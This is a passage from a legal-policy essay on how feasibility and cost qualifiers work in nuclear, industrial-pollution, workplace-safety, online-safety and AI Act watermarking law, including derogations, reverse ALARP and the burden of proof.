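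The NRC describes much the same drift as Fingleton. In 2021, when it rejected three petitions against its radiation rules, it explained that a licensee could comply with ALARA without reducing doses to an absolute minimum. It still holds that reading, but it now says that in practice people had come to expect licensees to use any available means of reducing a dose, "without a reasonable stopping point". Licensees also differ widely in what they will pay to avoid the same dose, and most pay far more than the value the NRC has published.

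A monetary threshold could have set a stopping point. The American Institute of Physics (AIP) gives $5,200 per person-rem as an example. A person-rem is one rem of dose to one person. Under the linear model, one rem (10 millisieverts) carries a 1 in 2,000 chance of fatal cancer, so the threshold values a prevented death at about $10 million. A licensee would have to buy a $1,000 shield that saves one person-rem, but could refuse a shield that saves the same dose and costs $50,000.

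The NRC has instead proposed a "graded approach", under which licensees must take stricter precautions as doses pass fixed thresholds below the limit. This is much easier to check than reasonableness. But a licensee whose doses are below a threshold would no longer have to take a further precaution just because it was cheap, and so could skip the $1,000 shield as well as the $50,000 one.

The proposal is harder to defend because the NRC has kept the linear model. The NRC found no alternative ready for use and cited research suggesting that if a safe threshold exists, it is no higher than 1 rem. The limit for workers is 5 rem a year. On the linear model, a worker who received that dose every year for 40 years would have a 10% chance of dying from a cancer caused by the radiation. The limit alone is therefore weak protection, so a duty to go below it matters.

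Ho Nieh, the NRC's chairman, told reporters that the agency was "just removing the ambiguity" and that the standards for workers and the public were not changing (McDermott, 2026, *As Trump boosts nuclear power, regulators seek to eliminate a longstanding radiation*). That is true of the basic limits, but the proposal would also let licensees apply for higher limits for members of the public in particular cases, and let some workers exceed an annual limit if their doses stay within a cap over several years. Pappas (2026), in *How could loosened radiation exposure rules affect public health?*, warned that people living near nuclear facilities could receive higher doses than they do now. Nuclear News' *A closer look at NRC’s proposed rule eliminating ALARA* (2026) reported that some radiation-protection experts supported the core of ALARA, and that one of them agreed people had misinterpreted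 it.

The NRC expects the whole proposal to save industry only about $9.5 million a year, spread over every kind of licensee from power stations to hospitals. Existing licensees could keep their current programmes, and Nieh expected little change at large operating reactors. The main benefit may come from new designs, because their developers would know in advance what they had to build. The estimate also leaves out some effects that the NRC could not quantify. Even so, it would probably be larger if unreasonable demands were as common and expensive as the NRC suggests.

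The proposal was not yet law when the public comment period closed on 31 August 2026. The American Nuclear Society's *NRC holds public meeting for proposed rule eliminating ALARA* notes that the NRC must respond to significant comments when it issues the final rule. In late July, the agency expected to issue the rule in the coming months. The US Energy Department had already stopped using ALARA.

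### When a higher standard is justified

A standard can rise for good reasons even if the risk stays the same. Suppose a filter would remove a risk valued at £10,000 over the life of a plant, and the disproportion factor is three. The operator may refuse the filter if it costs £80,000, but must fit it if mass production brings the price down to £25,000, as the law intends.

Now suppose the price stays at £80,000, but the owner of a new plant fits the filter anyway to avoid a six-month argument with an inspector. The purchase shows that the filter works and that the owner would pay £80,000 for a quick approval, but not that the safety benefit justifies the price. If an inspector then cites the new plant as good practice, every later operator has to pay for the filter because the first owner wanted to avoid a delay.

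In another version, the new plant's builder adds the filter for £25,000 while the walls are still open, but the owner of an old plant would have to rip out its ventilation at a cost of £200,000. The filter is therefore worthwhile only in the new plant. The EU's emission ranges allow for this difference by setting separate figures for new and existing plants. British good practice allows for it only if someone checks whether the practice is relevant to the particular plant, which the inspectors in the fuel-pool case at first failed to do.

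The fall in average doses that led to the lower British targets of 2006 may have happened because operators found cheap ways to keep workers away from radiation, because they spent too much, or because some of the dirtier plants closed. The average dose alone is not enough to tell which. A regulator would also need to know what each reduction cost, but according to Fingleton, most operators' ALARP assessments rely on qualitative arguments and few include a cost-benefit analysis. We therefore can't say how much of the rise in British nuclear standards was wasteful.

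New evidence of harm is another good reason to raise a standard, but regulators do not always act on it. In 2016 the NCRP, an American scientific council, recommended lowering the yearly dose limit for the lens of the eye from 15 rem to 5, because cataracts seemed to form at lower doses than previously thought. The NRC considers the findings preliminary and has left the limit at 15.

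## How the qualifiers are used to avoid the duty

A firm can limit what a feasibility duty requires of it by hiding what it can do. Other methods are open and often legal, because they rely on flexibility that lawmakers provided for good reasons.

### The lenient end of the range

Until the 2024 amendments, an authority could always choose the highest value in a BAT-AEL range. The European Commission's *Impact Assessment Report* (2022), which accompanied the proposal for those amendments, reports that 75 to 85% of permit limits were at the upper end of the range or above it. The figure comes from a study of the glass, pulp and paper, non-ferrous metals and wood-based panel industries.

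An earlier study by the consultancy Eunomia looked at 117 permits for cement works. Where the BAT conclusions gave a range, 64% of the limits were at the upper end, 18% at the lower end and 18% above the range. The share above the range probably overstates the problem, because more than half of those limits were for nitrogen oxides and met a looser standard for kilns that burn waste.

In the glass industry, the lower end of the emission range is mostly 40 to 80% below the upper end. Depending on the limit chosen within that range, one plant may lawfully emit up to five times as much as another that uses the same list of techniques.

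National practices explain part of the pattern. Flanders told the European Commission that it used the upper end of the range by default and did not consider the lower end "for political reasons". The Netherlands applied the lower end to new plants and set limits for existing plants 30% above it, unless the operator showed that the costs would outweigh the benefits. For the large coal boilers with a range of 65 to 150 milligrams, the Dutch default would be about 85 and the Flemish default 150.

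A high limit can be legitimate. The ranges are wide because plants differ, and business associations pointed out that cutting nitrogen oxides can increase carbon dioxide emissions. EURACOAL (2022), the European coal industry association, objected to the cost, saying that limits at the strictest end would burden many operators and "accelerate the loss of industry".

The Commission's figures for the largest plants burning solid fuel give that objection some support. Meeting the upper ends would cost these plants about €0.6 billion a year, and meeting the stricter lower ends about €5.7 billion. But the benefits would be about five times the costs at the upper ends and still about twice the costs at the lower ends, so the additional €5.1 billion would bring roughly €8.4 billion of benefits. The lower ends therefore seem worth their cost for these plants as a group, though not necessarily for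 each plant. The Commission warned against extending the cost figures to other industries.

A high emission limit can be justified, but it is evasive if nobody examined a stricter one. *Directive (EU) 2024/1785* (2024) criticised authorities for choosing the laxest value "without considering the potential of a given installation" to do better, and added that this discourages leading firms. It therefore introduced a duty for authorities to set the strictest achievable limit, based on the operator's own analysis of the whole range.

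The Commission did not expect a similar rule to change much, and its estimates assumed that only about 10% of existing plants would tighten their limits. Its interviews with national officials suggested that most operators would submit evidence for a higher limit rather than change how they produce. If so, disputes will be about the operator's feasibility analysis rather than the permit, and the outcome will depend on how closely the authority reads that analysis.

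### Derogations for disproportionate cost

An operator that cannot meet even the upper end may ask for a derogation. Under Article 15(4) of the 2010 directive, now Article 15(5), the authority may grant one if the cost of compliance would be disproportionate to the environmental benefit. The disproportionate cost must result from the plant's location, local environment or technical characteristics, not from the operator's weak finances.

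A case from the oil and gas industry shows how the calculation works. The operator of an offshore platform wanted a derogation for the platform's entire life, because modifications to meet the nitrogen oxide range would cost €39 million. They would prevent 60 tonnes of emissions a year from one unit and 700 from another. The European Commission valued the damage at about €20,000 per tonne:

yearly benefit = 760 tonnes × €20,000 = €15.2 million

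The modifications would therefore repay their cost to society in a little over two and a half years. The industry had cited the platform to show why long derogations were necessary, but on these figures it better shows why someone other than the operator should calculate the costs and benefits.

By 2019, authorities had reported 203 derogations at 130 installations, about one in 400 of those under the directive. Sweden accounted for about 40% of them. Twenty installations had derogations with no end date, and the longest of the others ran for 20 years.

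These numbers may understate the problem. A plant with a limit at the top of a generous range rarely needs a derogation. The large combustion plants also had until 2021 to comply, so most of their applications came too late to be counted. In Bulgaria alone, seven of the nine large coal power stations applied. Even a few derogations can do considerable harm. The Commission estimated that those in the glass industry caused about €42 million of damage a year while they were in force.

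Countries also calculated disproportion differently. Finland's handbook recommended putting a money value on the benefits, and allowed a derogation only if the costs exceeded the benefits. Poland had a handbook and a spreadsheet, designed for combustion plants. Italy relied on the expert judgement of its authorities, and Sweden decided case by case. Flanders had a guideline, but most applicants did not use it. A plant with the same costs and emissions could therefore qualify for a derogation in one country but not in another.

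*Experience of Derogations from IED BAT-AEL's*, a project of IMPEL, the European network of environmental authorities, reported in 2015 that disproportionate cost was difficult to define. Its second report, in 2017, found that the BAT conclusions were interpreted inconsistently and that harm to water was particularly hard to value. It recommended standard damage costs for each pollutant.

The 2024 directive adopted much of this advice. An operator may count capital and running costs, minus any financial gains from the new technique, but may not add wider social or economic costs, such as the effect of a closure on a town. The operator must express the benefits in money and use established damage costs where they exist. The authority must check the operator's cost figures against other sources, such as equipment suppliers or plants that recently installed the technique. It must also reassess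 each derogation at least every four years. Derogations from before July 2026 stay valid until the authority reassesses them, which it must do by July 2030.

The comparison must specify how far costs should exceed benefits, but the directive does not give a figure. It requires the Commission to adopt a standard method for assessing disproportion. Requiring costs to be 1.1 times the benefits would produce a very different number of derogations from requiring them to be 10 times the benefits, as the dispute over the word "gross" in British law shows.

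### A limit that cost cannot override

In case C-375/21 (2023), the EU's Court of Justice restricted derogations in another way. The case concerned Maritsa East 2, a power station in south-eastern Bulgaria that burns local high-sulphur lignite. Bruno (2024) sets out the facts in *Air Pollution as a Whole*. The BAT standard required the plant to remove 98.32% of its sulphur dioxide. In November 2018 the Bulgarian authorities adopted a target of 98% to reduce pollution in the area. A month later, they updated the plant's permit to require only 97% from some units and 97.5% from others.

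Removing 97% of the sulphur dioxide instead of 98.32% means that 3% escapes from the chimney instead of 1.68%, which is almost 80% more pollution. Reaching 98.32% would cost €156 million, compared with €20 million for 97%.

The permit allowed 570 milligrams of sulphur dioxide per cubic metre, more than four times the top of the general range of 10 to 130. The European Commission reported a comparison with that range, which is a little unfair because the BAT conclusions already allowed some existing lignite plants to emit up to 320. If 3% of the sulphur dioxide corresponds to 570 milligrams, 1.68% corresponds to 319, so the 98.32% target was apparently the rate needed to meet this higher limit, and the plant obtained a derogation from a limit that was already an exception.

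An environmental association, Za Zemyata, challenged the permit. The local court dismissed the case because it thought the stricter target would cost too much for the benefit, and it refused to examine the municipality's air quality plan. On appeal, Bulgaria's Supreme Administrative Court asked the Court of Justice how the derogation fitted with the EU's limits on pollution in the surrounding air, which the area had persistently exceeded.

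The Court of Justice held that an authority must consider all pollutants and sources together before it grants a derogation. If the derogation would contribute to a breach of the air quality limits, the authority must refuse it. Where pollution already exceeds the limits, the authority may grant a derogation only within a properly implemented plan to reduce it. Maritsa East 2 was the largest of four similar plants in the area, and households polluted the air too, but the operator could not use the other sources as an excuse.

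Bruno notes that the Court went further than its Advocate General, Juliane Kokott. She relied mainly on the air quality plans, which leave national authorities some discretion, while the judges applied the limits directly. The 2024 directive now prohibits any derogation that could put compliance with environmental quality standards at risk. This protects people near a plant when a cost-benefit calculation goes against them, but only for pollutants that have such a standard.

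Some derogations are reasonable. The oil and gas producers' association mentioned units that run only in severe frosts. Such a unit needs the same expensive equipment as one that runs all year, but the equipment would prevent little pollution. This reason is based on how the plant runs, and anyone can check it against the operating hours. A derogation deserves more suspicion if its figures come only from the operator, or if it has no end date, since equipment may become cheaper and the plant may run more often than planned.

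### Reverse ALARP

The loopholes described so far excuse a firm from doing something new. Reverse ALARP is the argument that a firm may remove a safeguard it already has because the safeguard costs more than its benefit justifies.

Suppose, with invented figures, that a gas detection system costs £6,000 a year to run and removes a risk valued at £1,000 a year. The firm argues that switching it off would save six times as much as it would lose, and an ordinary cost-benefit analysis would support this. But if the disproportion factor for the site is ten, the firm must spend up to £10,000 a year to remove that risk, so it has to keep the system. The firm's argument leaves out the margin in favour of safety that it would have to apply when deciding whether to install the system.

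The purchase price also matters. Suppose the system costs £80,000 to install and lasts ten years. A firm without one would pay £140,000, including £60,000 in running costs, for a benefit of £10,000. The ratio is 14, so the firm could refuse to buy it. A firm that already has one would save only the running costs by removing it. The ratio is then 6, so the firm must keep it. The law may therefore treat two otherwise identical sites differently. This is economically sound because the £80,000 can't be recovered, but it gives firms another reason to hesitate before installing anything beyond the minimum.

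HSE generally responds that good practice is the minimum. Its withdrawn guidance for chemical sites required controls to meet "authoritative good practice irrespective of situation based risk estimates". If gas detection is good practice for that kind of site, the firm's calculation does not justify omitting it.

The harder cases concern safeguards that go beyond good practice. The operator has to estimate the risk without such a safeguard before deciding which risk band the site belongs in, since the safeguard may be the only reason the risk is low. Otherwise, the operator might find the risk broadly acceptable and infer that it can remove the safeguard, because good practice is normally enough in that band.

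Removing a safeguard is legitimate if the hazard has changed or, as HSE accepts, turns out to be smaller than people thought. A firm that no longer stores a gas does not need to detect it, and a firm may replace an old system with a better one. In each case the firm has a reason other than the cost of the safeguard. The Bulgarian permit is closer to reverse ALARP, since the authorities relaxed a target they had set a month earlier and gave cost as the reason.

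### Splitting the problem

A firm can make a safety measure look too expensive by dividing up its benefits. Suppose a shut-off valve costs £60,000 and reduces the risk from three kinds of leak, with each reduction worth £4,000. If the firm must spend up to ten times the value of a reduction, each one alone justifies up to £40,000, and a firm that assesses them separately will reject the valve each time. Together they justify £120,000, so the firm must install it.

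A firm can get the same result by leaving benefits out. HSE noted that a safety measure may also avoid clean-up costs, higher insurance premiums and equipment damage, so an analysis that counts only casualties may understate its value. The withdrawn guidance also described operators who select a "representative subset" of possible accidents for detailed study. Selecting a subset is sensible at a site with hundreds of scenarios, but a measure that mainly prevents accidents outside the subset will appear to have almost no benefit.

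Firms may also split a site to stay below the size at which a duty begins. Under the 2024 directive, the rules for pig farms start at 350 livestock units, and a fattening pig counts as 0.3 of a unit. A farm with 1,500 such pigs has 450 units and is covered. If the owner divides it on paper into two farms of 750 pigs, each has 225 units and neither is covered. The European Parliament and Council therefore called on member states to let authorities treat neighbouring farms as one if they share an operator or their operators have economic or legal ties. Splitting a site avoids the duty altogether, whereas splitting the benefits of a valve weakens a duty that still applies.

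The judgment on Maritsa East 2 addresses a related problem. Each of several power stations can truthfully say that its share of the local pollution is too small to justify an expensive filter, but if the authority accepts this from all of them, the air remains unhealthy. Where a legal limit exists, the Court's requirement to add up all the sources prevents this.

A larger unit of assessment is not always better. On the offshore platform, one unit accounted for 700 of the 760 tonnes. If the €39 million were divided equally between the two units, modification would repay its cost in about 17 months for the larger polluter and about 16 years for the other. An operator that modified only the larger polluter would still prevent 92% of the emissions in question. Assessing the units separately is legitimate here, provided the operator can modify one without the other.

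A regulator should assess two measures separately if a firm can adopt them separately, and should count all the benefits of each. A single measure that prevents several kinds of harm should still get one assessment, and sources that share one pollution limit should be included in one calculation.

### Letting the regulated party decide

A firm that can define feasibility itself, without review, does not need any of these arguments. The American case *Environmental Defense Center v. EPA* (2003) concerned such an arrangement. Municipal storm sewers carry rain, and whatever it washes off the streets, into rivers. The Clean Water Act requires towns to have permits for these sewers and to reduce the pollution from them "to the maximum extent practicable". In 1999 the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) extended the permit system to smaller towns. It had deliberately not defined the phrase precisely,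 so that each town could adapt its measures to local conditions.

Under the 1999 rule, a town could join a general permit by filing a notice that described its own programme. The programme had to cover six subjects, including public education, illegal connections to the sewers and runoff from building sites. But the rule did not require the permitting authority to check whether the proposed measures would reduce pollution as far as practicable, so a town that promised only a few leaflets and an annual inspection would still be covered.

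The Ninth Circuit, a federal appeals court in the western United States, held this part of the rule unlawful because, in the majority's view, it let the towns decide what the statute required of them. The court also objected that the public had no adequate opportunity to see the notices or ask for a hearing. It sent the rule back to the EPA, but did not object to towns drafting their own programmes.

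The EPA did not adopt a permanent fix until 2016. An authority can now write all the requirements into the general permit, in which case a town's notice no longer determines what the town must do. Or it can review each town's proposals, let the public comment, and then turn the proposals into enforceable terms.

Letting the regulated party write the first draft makes sense because a town knows where its drains run and an operator knows its boiler. A national agency would probably write a worse draft. AI companies that write their own safety frameworks can make the same argument. It supports letting them propose measures, but not letting them decide whether those measures are enough. The sign of abuse is that nobody with the power to reject the plan has read it.

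Review also takes staff, which is probably one reason the EPA first chose a system of notices for several thousand small towns. An authority with too few engineers may approve whatever it receives, which in practice still leaves the decision to the town or firm.

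## Who must prove what was feasible, and who checks

Even an authority with enough engineers may be unable to find out whether a firm could have done more. The burden of proof then decides who loses, and it can matter more than the wording of the duty.

### The burden on the accused

Under British law, the firm loses if the evidence on what was practicable is inconclusive, even in a criminal trial. Section 40 of the *Health and Safety at Work etc. Act 1974* requires an accused firm to show that no further precaution was reasonably practicable. In February 1975 an MP asked for the burden of proof to move to the prosecution, and the minister, Harold Walker, refused. He wrote that defendants would already have considered what was practicable, because their duty required it (UK Parliament, *HC Deb 18 February 1975 vol 886 c325W*). The National Coal Board had not considered this before the death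 in the *Edwards* case, and lost for that reason.

Defendants later argued that section 40 conflicted with the presumption of innocence in the European Convention on Human Rights, and that judges should read it as imposing only an evidential burden. A defendant would then only have to produce enough evidence to raise the issue, and the prosecution would have to disprove the defence beyond reasonable doubt. Under a legal burden, the defendant must prove the defence on the balance of probabilities. Suppose a jury thinks it 70% likely that a firm could reasonably have fitted another guard. The jury must convict if the burden is legal, but acquit if it is evidential, because 70% falls short of proof beyond reasonable doubt. A firm with a legal burden also loses if the jury thinks the chances are even.

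In May 2002 a Crown Court judge held that section 40 imposed only an evidential burden, according to *Health and safety prosecutions*, a note by the law firm CMS. Other Crown Court rulings conflicted with his, and the Court of Appeal settled the matter that December in *R v Davies*. Mr Davies ran a plant hire firm, and a reversing digger had crushed one of his subcontractors to death. The court accepted that a person might be convicted under section 40 while a reasonable doubt remained, but held that the legal burden was justified.

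The Court of Appeal's *AH Ltd & Anor, R. v* (2021) sets out the reasons. Mr Davies had chosen to work in a regulated field, and he knew better than anyone what he could have done. If defendants bore only an evidential burden, trials would focus on what the authority thought they should have done, and in complicated cases the defendant might be the only one with the relevant expertise. The prosecution still had to prove that Mr Davies owed the duty and had exposed people to a risk, and he did not face prison.

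That last reason no longer applies, because a 2008 act introduced prison sentences of up to two years. In *R v Chargot* (2008), Lord Hope thought the burden was still proportionate. The Court of Appeal held that it was bound by his view in a 2021 case about a nursing home resident who died after scalding water entered her bath. The company's lawyers had argued that experts for both sides now help the jury in almost every such trial. They added that the prosecution has to prove dangerous driving in the ordinary way, although road accidents injured 160,597 people in 2018.

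These arguments are good for a bath valve, because HSE can know as much about valves as a nursing home does. They are weaker for a refinery, or for an AI model whose developer employs most of the people who understand it.

### What the prosecution must prove first

The burden moves to the firm only after the prosecution has proved its part, and under *Chargot* the prosecution has little to prove. Shaun Riley was driving a dumper truck on a building site in 2003 when it tipped over and buried him in soil. CMS's *R v Chargot* notes that nobody saw the accident and investigators never established its exact cause. The House of Lords rejected the employer's argument that the prosecution had to identify what the employer had done wrong. The 1974 act requires a result, that people are not exposed to risk, so the prosecution only has to prove that the employer did not achieve it. When someone has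 been hurt at work, the accident will usually be enough to prove this.

The Court of Appeal case *EGS Ltd, R. v* (2009) concerned a small company that had fitted the electrics to a pair of steel gates at a block of flats. A nine-year-old boy leaned through a 160-millimetre gap, pressed the exit button on the inside of the pillar, and was crushed as the gates opened. An industry witness said installers commonly put the button there, and an HSE specialist agreed that no standard forbade it. The trial judge stopped this part of the case because he thought the company could not have foreseen the risk.

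The Court of Appeal reversed him. The prosecution had to prove a risk that was more than trivial or fanciful, but not that the company should have noticed it. Whether anyone could have foreseen the accident might matter later, when the company tried to prove its defence. The ruling did not convict the company, but it means a firm that has followed common practice may still have to explain itself to a jury. Recognition by HSE is therefore more useful to a firm than evidence that others in its trade do the same.

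The prosecution must show more if nobody has been hurt. Lord Hope said it must then identify the particular risk and prove in what respects the firm breached its duty. Section 40 is therefore much less helpful to the authority when a new technology has not yet caused an accident, because the authority must first understand the hazard well enough to describe it.

### Evidence that arrives later

An inspector can also serve a notice without a prosecution. In April 2013, inspectors on a North Sea installation found corroded stairs and gratings around the helicopter deck, and one of them struck a panel with a fire axe to test it. They concluded that someone could fall through, and served a prohibition notice. Chevron, the operator, appealed and sent the metal to a laboratory. The results, which came in March 2014, showed that all the metal passed the British Standard strength test except the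 panel damaged by the axe.

In *HM Inspector of Health and Safety v Chevron North Sea Limited* (2018), the UK Supreme Court unanimously held that the tribunal may use any evidence about the state of the metal on the day the notice was served. HSE's inspector had argued that it should consider only what he knew, or ought to have known, at that time. The judges disagreed because the appeal is against the notice, not the inspector's opinion. The notice was wrong even though the inspector had been right to act. In *HSE appeals*, a briefing for Scottish solicitors, Gunnyeon (2018) observed that such notices had previously been hard to overturn even when a company could show that there had been no risk.

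The case was about danger, but the same section governs appeals against improvement notices, so a firm could probably use later evidence about feasibility too. These notices order a firm to fix a breach. The firm could, for example, commission a test to show that a guard would have jammed the machine it had at the time, and HSE could use a test to show the opposite. Neither side could rely on a guard invented after the notice was served, because the tribunal still judges the facts as they stood on that day.

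The type of notice determines whether the firm or its workers are disadvantaged during the wait for this evidence. A prohibition notice normally stays in force during the appeal, and a firm that ignores it commits an offence even if the tribunal later cancels the notice. An appeal against an improvement notice suspends the notice, so workers may have to wait for the protection.

### Checking before operation

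Chevron's stairs were already in use when the inspectors arrived. At the most dangerous sites, the operator must also make its case to a regulator before it starts operating. An offshore installation may not operate until HSE has accepted its safety case, and a new major chemical site must send HSE a safety report and wait for HSE's conclusions. Factories covered by the EU's pollution directive need a permit before they operate.

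If the evidence is inconclusive at this stage, the plant does not start. The operator therefore bears the burden of proof without a trial and before anyone is hurt. Changes are also cheaper before the plant is built, which is one reason HSE treats good practice at the design stage as essential.

But the authority has to rely on predictions, and an operator that loses money every month it waits for approval may agree to a needless measure, as Fingleton found in the nuclear industry. A court that rules after an accident has better evidence of what can go wrong. However, it mostly examines firms that had accidents, and a precaution can look more obvious after a death than it did before.

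British law uses both methods at major hazard sites. Section 40 applies to prosecutions under the 2015 regulations on chemical sites and offshore safety cases, so a prosecuted operator must still prove that it could not reasonably have done more, even if HSE accepted its safety case.

### When a breach is not proof

EU data protection law also puts the burden of proof on the firm, but treats the harm as weaker evidence that the firm failed in its duty. In case C-340/21, hackers stole and published the data of millions of people from Bulgaria's tax agency. One of those affected, known as VB, sued the agency for compensation. The GDPR requires a controller, the body that decides how and why to process personal data, to take security measures that are appropriate given the state of the art, the cost and the risk.

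The EU's Court of Justice ruled on 14 December 2023 that the breach did not in itself show that the agency's security was inappropriate. *A Closer Look at the GDPR's Security Requirements* (2024) explains that the controller must still prove that its measures were appropriate, and that a court must examine their substance. Written security policies are therefore not enough if nobody followed them.

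The second half of the ruling probably matters more in practice than the first, which seems to favour controllers. If neither side can show whether a better access control was available at a reasonable cost, the controller loses on that point, much as a British employer would. The ruling mainly protects a controller that kept good records of why it chose its measures but was unlucky. That seems right for security, because a skilled attacker can defeat reasonable precautions.

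### A power that waits for accreditation

Under section 121 of the *Online Safety Act 2023*, Ofcom, the British communications regulator, has to establish feasibility before a firm has to act. Ofcom can order an online service to use "accredited technology" against terrorism content or child sexual abuse material if this is "necessary and proportionate". For child sexual abuse material, the order can also cover content that users send privately. Many private messages are end-to-end encrypted, so only the sender and the recipient can read them.

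Messaging companies objected while the law was still a bill. In September 2023 a minister told the House of Lords that Ofcom could issue a notice only where scanning was technically feasible and a technology had been accredited as accurate enough. The power stayed in the act, but Ofcom could not yet order anyone to use a scanner.

Before Ofcom can use the power, it must advise the government on minimum standards of accuracy, the government must set them, and Ofcom or a body it appoints must accredit technologies against them, as Ofcom's *Consultation* (2024) explains. Ofcom (2026) reports that its work during 2025 was still preparatory. On 8 May 2026 it published its advice and its guidance on how it would use the power. The government published the *Minimum standards of accuracy in the detection of terrorism and CSEA content* (2026) on 4 September.

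The next step is to set up the accreditation scheme. Ofcom's *Technology Notices Accreditation Feasibility Study* (2025), by the consultancy PUBLIC, estimated that this would take 6 to 14 months and that accrediting a technology would take another 4 to 9. Counting from September 2026, the first accreditation would come between July 2027 and August 2028, or earlier if Ofcom had already begun. The study estimated first-year costs of £1.2 million to £9.3 million for a scheme with independent performance tests, and £233,000 to £1.8 million for one with audits alone. MLex's *UK regulator sets out standards for online child abuse, terrorism detection tools* (2026) reported that Ofcom had chosen audits and rejected compulsory independent testing. Audits are quicker and cheaper, but they probably give more weight to evidence from the companies that want to sell the tools.

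Accreditation would show that a tool is accurate, but not that it can work on a particular service. According to A&O Shearman's *Ofcom publishes article detailing its 2026 priorities for online safety* (2026), Ofcom has said it will assess technical feasibility in every case and count the cost of the technology when considering proportionality. Ofcom's draft guidance tied feasibility to how a service is configured. In a response to the consultation, Shurson, Keenan and O Floinn asked Ofcom to explain what this meant for encryption.

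The answer could decide whether the power has any effect on encrypted services. If Ofcom must take the existing configuration as given, a provider can make scanning infeasible by how it designs its service. The American rule on telephone networks avoids this problem by barring an incumbent from refusing a connection merely because it would have to modify its equipment. If Ofcom can demand a redesign, "technically feasible" gives providers very little protection, and the dispute is then mainly about privacy and free expression. Index on Censorship's *Breaking encryption is legally & practically unworkable* (2025) argues that notices would in effect end access to end-to-end encrypted messaging in the United Kingdom and breach human rights law.

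One proposed solution is to scan content on the user's phone before the app encrypts it. *UK leaves client-side scanning out of new child safety rules* (Martin, 2026) reported on 16 November that Ofcom had said it had no power under the act to regulate devices. Ofcom was finalising separate rules that require large platforms to look for previously unknown abuse images only in content that users share publicly. If the limit on regulating devices also applies to notices under section 121, it rules out the main way to scan encrypted messages without weakening the encryption.

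Ofcom can also order a provider to use its "best endeavours" to develop or find a technology that meets the government's standards for detecting child abuse material. The provider would have to try but would not have to succeed. On the wording of the act, such an order requires published standards but not an accredited product, so the lack of an accredited product may no longer prevent Ofcom from making one.

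### How closely American courts check the agency

In the United States, OSHA must also show that a limit on a toxic substance is feasible before setting it, and the industry can challenge that finding in court. How closely judges review the finding depends on whether the dispute is about the meaning of "feasible" or about the facts.

From 1984, courts accepted an agency's reasonable reading of an unclear statute. The Supreme Court ended that practice in *Loper Bright Enterprises v. Raimondo* (2024). Judges must now find the best reading themselves, although they may still learn from the agency's view. If a new law requires safety measures "to the extent feasible" and the agency reads this as excluding cost, a court that finds the opposite reading more convincing no longer has to defer to the agency. This change doesn't affect the Cotton Dust decision, because the Supreme Court interpreted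 the statute itself in 1981, before the practice began.

*Loper Bright* had much less effect on how courts review an agency's factual findings than on how they review its legal interpretations. OSHA's findings stand if "substantial evidence" in the record supports them, so judges who doubt that foundries can meet a lead limit must still uphold it if OSHA's evidence is adequate. OSHA can fail this test, as the brass and bronze ingot makers' successful challenge showed.

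Court review is harder to predict when a phrase mixes law with judgement. The Supreme Court accepted that Congress may leave an agency some discretion by using words such as "appropriate" or "reasonable". Judges then check that the agency stayed within its limits and reasoned properly. The Court's examples did not include "feasible". There is a good argument that "reasonably practicable" also leaves discretion, but "technically feasible" looks more like a question of meaning and fact.

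A different doctrine applies to OSHA's noise rule because the agency would be interpreting its own regulation. In *Kisor v. Wilkie* (2019), the Supreme Court allowed deference only if a regulation is genuinely ambiguous, and said that courts should rarely defer to a reading that conflicts with an earlier one. OSHA has accepted comparing the cost of noise controls with that of ear protectors for decades, which would weaken its case if it tried again to abandon the comparison.

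## The legal duty to mark AI-generated content

The European Commission and a group of independent experts tried to settle many questions about feasibility under Article 50(2) of the AI Act in advance. The experts' code of practice appeared on 10 June 2026, and the Commission's guidelines followed on 20 July, two weeks before the duty began to apply. Neither document is legally binding, but a provider can find a clearer answer in them than in the Act on whether its image generator needs a watermark.

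### What the qualifier limits

The first sentence of Article 50(2) requires marking and detectability. The European Commission treats these as two linked duties, so a provider that watermarks its images but gives nobody the means to read the watermark has not complied. The words "as far as this is technically feasible" appear only in the second sentence, which deals with the quality of the technical solutions.

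Taken literally, the feasibility qualifier therefore limits how good the marking must be, but does not excuse a provider from marking at all. The words "as far as" also make the duty a matter of degree. Suppose a watermark for music can survive compression but not re-recording through a microphone. The provider must still use it, because partial robustness is feasible.

The Commission does not always keep to this literal reading. It accepts that scenes in a video game may go unmarked if the game generates them in real time, nobody records or shares them, marking is not technically feasible and the players know that AI made them. This is sensible because a scene that disappears at once can hardly deceive anyone later. But the Commission is applying the feasibility qualifier to the first sentence, where the legislature did not put it, and a court might want another reason for the exemption.

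The second sentence requires four qualities. The examples in the table are invented.

| Quality | What the Commission means by it | Example of a failure |
|---|---|---|
| Effective | The solution detects the provider's marks and helps people distinguish its output from other content | The detector returns a code that ordinary users cannot understand |
| Reliable | It identifies unaltered output accurately, across everything the system generates | The detector recognises photographs but misses line drawings |
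| Robust | It still works after common alterations and deliberate attacks | Cropping a picture removes the mark |
| Interoperable | Detection works across systems, whichever marking technique each provider uses | A reader has to try twenty detectors, one after another |

These qualities can conflict. A public detector makes marking more effective, but it also lets attackers check whether they have removed the mark. The Commission therefore assesses the combination of techniques, so that one technique may make up for another's weakness.

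The Commission makes the marking duty easier to meet by reading Article 50(5) leniently. That paragraph requires people to receive the information by the time they are first exposed to the content. For marking, the Commission counts first exposure as the moment when someone who wants to check the content's origin opens the detector. People who never suspect that a picture is AI-generated may therefore never see the information in its mark. Article 50(4) separately requires visible labels on deepfakes and some published text, but that duty applies to those who use the system professionally.

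### Objective feasibility at both ends of the market

The Commission calls a solution technically feasible if a provider can implement it with "currently available technology, methods, and engineering practices", within the technical architecture and operating environment concerned. A provider need not use a technique that is undeveloped or not on the market. The test does not consider the provider's own resources, so a start-up cannot claim that watermarking is infeasible because it has no engineer who understands it.

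The same rule might also help the strongest provider. Suppose a leading laboratory invents a watermark that survives screenshots, cropping and repainting, and keeps it secret. Its rivals cannot buy it, and outside experts have not been able to accept it as good practice. If a provider's own capabilities are irrelevant, the laboratory could argue that it need not use the watermark either. The UK Supreme Court took the opposite approach in *Baker*, where two companies could have been liable earlier than the rest because they knew more about the danger of noise.

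An authority could answer that the technique is plainly available to the laboratory, and that the Commission, which wanted to prevent excuses, did not mean to create one for the leading laboratory. This view seems better, but the guidelines do not clearly adopt it. If the laboratory is right, the ratchet effect also gives it a reason not to publish or license its invention.

The reference to technical architecture creates a different problem for the many companies that build chatbots on someone else's model and receive only the finished text. A text watermark slightly influences the model's choice of words. BSA's *Joint Industry Statement* (2026), which four technology trade associations signed on 3 July, objected that these companies cannot add one without access to the stage where the model generates its output.

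If the architecture includes whatever model the company chose, the watermark is infeasible and the company has a defence, but the watermark may be feasible if the company could have chosen another supplier. Ofcom faces a similar question with encrypted messaging. The Commission leans towards the stricter answer, because it lets a provider rely on marking by its model supplier but still holds the provider responsible for the result.

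### When cost is an excuse

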